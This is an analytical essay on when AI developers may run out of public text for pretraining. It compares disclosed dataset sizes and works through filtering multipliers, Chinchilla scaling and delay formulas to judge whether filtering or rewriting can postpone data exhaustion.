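The table shows the sizes of some large training sets. Most of the figures come from the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a web page that collects developers' own reports about open-weight models. The last comes from Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

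| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion, including images |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 trillion |

If the Llama 3.1 dataset had grown 2.4-fold a year, it would have passed 80 trillion tokens by June 2026. The disclosed datasets are less than half that size and haven't grown since the spring of 2025. Several leading developers don't publish their token counts, so this may reflect open models more than frontier models.

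Growth in compute provides another check on the forecast date. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal training run of C operations needs √(20C/6) tokens. That is about 41 trillion tokens for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 410 trillion for a run of 5 × 10²⁸. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, runs will reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations around the middle of 2028, which matches the original forecast. Slower growth would push the date back.

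After filtering and deduplication, Microsoft AI had gathered 29.2 trillion unique tokens from its own web crawl, Common Crawl, PDFs, books, journals and public code. Epoch AI's central estimate implies about 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web alone. Part of the gap may exist because Microsoft's crawler skips pages whose owners have opted out and the company tried to remove AI-generated text. With Epoch AI's repetition factor of about four, Microsoft's collection would amount to about 115 trillion effective tokens, near the bottom of the forecast's range.

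Microsoft didn't use all the text it had. It went through its mathematical text 5.3 times on average, but used only enough general web text for about half a pass and enough of its remaining multilingual text for 6% of a pass. Across all categories, the run of 30 trillion tokens can have included at most about 17 trillion different ones. Microsoft evidently valued another pass over mathematics more than a first pass over the remaining web pages. That preference partly reflects its goals, since code, science and mathematics made up 85% of the score it used to choose the mixture.

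### Filtering and the total supply

A filter's effect on the supply follows from three numbers:

effective supply = size of the pool × retention rate × token multiplier.

All three have to refer to the same pool, and the supply grows only if the multiplier exceeds one divided by the retention rate.

FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so each token it keeps would have to be worth 11.5 FineWeb tokens for the filtered set to match the full pool. At the advertised factor of ten, the filtered set is worth 1.3/15 × 10, or 0.87 times as much as the pool. But that factor comes from comparing FineWeb-Edu with Matrix, a different dataset. Compared with FineWeb, the multiplier on MMLU is at least about nine, which makes the filtered set worth at least about 0.8 times as much as the pool. The measurement is too rough to rule out that the two are equal on MMLU, but on HellaSwag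 filtering loses more than 90% of the pool's value.

DCLM-Baseline keeps about 16% of the tokens in its RefinedWeb-style pool, so it needs a multiplier of about six to be worth as much as the whole pool. The BETR study measured a multiplier of 2.6, which makes the filtered text worth about 42% of the pool. The table applies the same calculation to other experiments.

| Filter and measure | Share kept | Multiplier needed | Multiplier measured | Value per pool token |
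|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, MMLU | 8.7% | 11.5 | At least about 9 | At least about 0.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu, HellaSwag | 8.7% | 11.5 | Slightly below 1 | Below 0.09 |
| DCLM's filter, ten benchmarks | 16% | 6 | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| BETR on Nemotron-CC, its ten target benchmarks | 10% | 10 | About 9 | About 0.9 |
| Bicleaner, translation loss | 40% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| PreSelect, several benchmarks | 10% | 10 | More than 10 | More than 1 |

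Only PreSelect clearly yields a subset worth as much for training as the full pool it came from, in an experiment with one-billion-parameter models and a pool of 300 billion tokens. Poor text harms small models most, so the result is unlikely to hold for a run large enough to exhaust the web.

Filtering is worthwhile while compute limits training more than data does, but it can't make the supply of text last longer. Training on raw text isn't expected to give better results than training on filtered text until around 10³⁰ operations, about 20 times the compute at which Epoch AI expects public text to run out, so some filtering should still help when the text runs out.

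Methods that recover more good text from the same pages increase the supply. The Nemotron-CC team changed the text extraction and filtering rules and got 1.6 times as much high-quality text, without discarding other text in exchange.

### Counting the same improvement twice

Epoch AI's stock of 300 trillion tokens consists of text that has already passed a quality filter, and the datasets behind the growth trend were filtered too. Multiplying the stock by a filter's multiplier could therefore count the same gain twice.

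If developers can use 20% of a 510-trillion-token web, they have 102 trillion usable tokens, enough for ten datasets of 10 trillion. If each usable token is worth five ordinary ones, the supply is equivalent to 510 trillion ordinary tokens, but each dataset is now equivalent to 50 trillion. The supply is still enough for only ten datasets, because the multiplier increases the supply and the size of each dataset by the same factor.

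Better data can postpone exhaustion only if it improves on the data that developers already use. BETR's compute multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 on one pool and 2.5 on the other, and both filters keep a similar share of the text. A roughly twofold improvement is therefore a more reasonable assumption than a tenfold one. Even twofold may be too high, because BETR did worse than DCLM's filter on benchmarks it hadn't targeted.

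The same problem can arise with repetition and algorithmic progress. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, a human token yielded 18 to 56 effective tokens, mostly because the models read the text many times, and Epoch AI's estimate of the stock already includes repetition. Estimates of algorithmic progress also include better data. *Will we run out of data?* cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.5-fold a year, partly because models made better use of data. Nobody knows how large that part is, so a forecast that includes this trend shouldn't add a separate allowance for better datasets.

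### How much less text does a developer need?

If one new token improves a model as much as five old ones, a developer who keeps the model the same size and stops training at the old level of performance needs only a fifth as many tokens. Most developers instead use the compute they save to train a better model.

The Chinchilla law shows how much text they would then use. With a budget of C = 6ND, the number of parameters is C/(6D), so the loss above its floor is

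A · (6D/C)^α + B/(mD)^β.

The best D is where a small increase lowers the second term by exactly as much as it raises the first. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D^(α+β) = (βB/αA) · (C/6)^α · m^(−β).

The multiplier appears only in the last factor. At a fixed budget, it therefore changes the best number of tokens by a factor of

m^(−β/(α+β)).

With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponent is −0.46, and a multiplier of five cuts the number of tokens to 48% of the original. With the refitted constants, the figure is 44%. The developer uses the rest of the benefit to train a model about twice as large. If the developer fixes both the model size and the budget, the run takes as many tokens as before and the entire benefit is a lower loss.

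To turn this into a delay, suppose that datasets grow g-fold a year and the stock stays constant. A one-off multiplier that applies in full is equivalent to a stock m times larger. Datasets take T more years to reach it, where g^T = m, so

T = ln m / ln g.

Holding the budget fixed multiplies the delay by β/(α+β), which roughly halves it. The table uses 2.4-fold annual growth, and its ranges cover both sets of constants.

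| Improvement over current data | Tokens needed at a fixed budget | Delay, applied in full | Delay at a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70–73% | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| 5 | 44–48% | 1.8 years | 0.8–0.9 years |
| 10 | 31–35% | 2.6 years | 1.2–1.3 years |

Epoch AI's own results fit this formula fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that adding private text, such as social media posts and messages, could raise the stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, about six times the indexed web, and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, compared with the two years the formula gives. Because demand grows exponentially, even large changes in the stock or its quality move the date only a little.

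Overtraining, by contrast, uses up public text sooner. A developer who wants a smaller model that is cheap to run might use five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, which takes √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens for the same compute. Epoch AI calculates that this would bring exhaustion forward to 2027. It would cancel almost all the benefit of a fivefold improvement in data quality at a fixed budget. MAI-Thinking-1 trained on over 800 tokens per active parameter, more than 40 times the usual compute-optimal ratio, so the choice of model size can affect the demand for text more than any filter does.

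The delay also depends on how fast datasets grow. If they grew by only 50% a year, a fivefold improvement applied in full would postpone exhaustion by four years instead of 1.8. The disclosed datasets have grown more slowly than that since 2025.

### Can quality keep improving?

A one-off improvement in data quality delays exhaustion by at most a few years, so a longer delay requires continuing gains. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and a stock of 400 trillion, datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would use up the stock in 2028. If data also became 1.5 times more valuable each year, the stock would last until about 2032 with the gain applied in full, or late 2029 at fixed budgets. To postpone exhaustion indefinitely, the value of data would have to grow 2.4-fold a year with the gain applied in full, or five- to sevenfold at fixed budgets.

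Filtering alone can't supply gains like these. In the example that reaches 2032, each token would have to be worth about 24 tokens of 2024's already filtered text, with no tokens removed from the stock. A stricter filter would raise the multiplier but keep fewer tokens. *Will we run out of data?* similarly concludes that data selection in general brings modest gains. It cites one study in which pruning helped less than tripling the dataset, and another in which selection was worth about 20% more data, which would be a delay of less than three months by the delay formula.

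Rewriting looks more promising because it adds training text without discarding the original. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, rewriting gave 3.4 to 8.6 times as many effective tokens as repeating the same human text. Each training token was worth about as much as a fresh one, so nearly all of the benefit came from the larger supply. If the result held at frontier scale, it would delay exhaustion by 1.4 to 2.5 years. Better training methods could extend the delay. Kim and colleagues measured token multipliers of 2.1 for stronger weight decay and 3.8 for an ensemble, neither of which discards text. These gains may overlap with those from rewriting, though, since both approaches reduce the harm from repetition.

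Developers already use rewritten text in large runs. According to the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, Arcee's Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens from a dataset curated by Datology AI, for which more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens were generated. The training data for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web pages. These figures show that rewriting is practical at scale, but not how many human-written tokens the synthetic text replaced.

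These gains may shrink as training runs get larger. Microsoft AI reports that this often happens with new datasets, and gives an example from an earlier generation of models. It trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with a mixture heavy in science and mathematics and the other with more code. The science-heavy model was better at predicting held-out scientific text early in training, as expected from smaller runs, but the code-heavy model overtook it halfway through.

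The likely cause was two sources of high-quality scientific text that contained many near-duplicates and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Microsoft AI thinks these sources helped small models a great deal but helped large ones less. The runs used nearly 3 × 10²⁴ operations each, far more than most of the experiments behind published multipliers, so this is unusually direct evidence that quality can't always replace variety. After Microsoft AI began to test how each mixture scaled, it still preferred the same mixture when it used 2.8 times as much compute, so developers can at least look for the problem.

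Rewritten text could have the same limit. *RePro* lists limited diversity and a weaker resemblance to real text among the known problems of synthetic pretraining data. Rewriting a page a hundred times may help a model learn that page's facts more reliably, but it doesn't add facts from other pages.

The two cases therefore differ on whether developers can keep increasing the value they get from each available human token in very large runs. If they can, it matters little when datasets reach the size of the public web. If the gains are one-off, improvements of the size measured so far would postpone exhaustion by roughly one to three years.

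The existing evidence fits a one-off gain better than a compounding one, mainly because nobody has shown compounding gains at scale. Yu and Xiong's largest model had 2 billion parameters and got 18 effective tokens from each human token, the lowest figure in their experiments. The amount of human text also varied between their runs, so model size may not be the cause. Repeating the experiment with models of 10 billion parameters or more, and with several successive rounds of improved rewriting, would directly test whether gains compound at scale.
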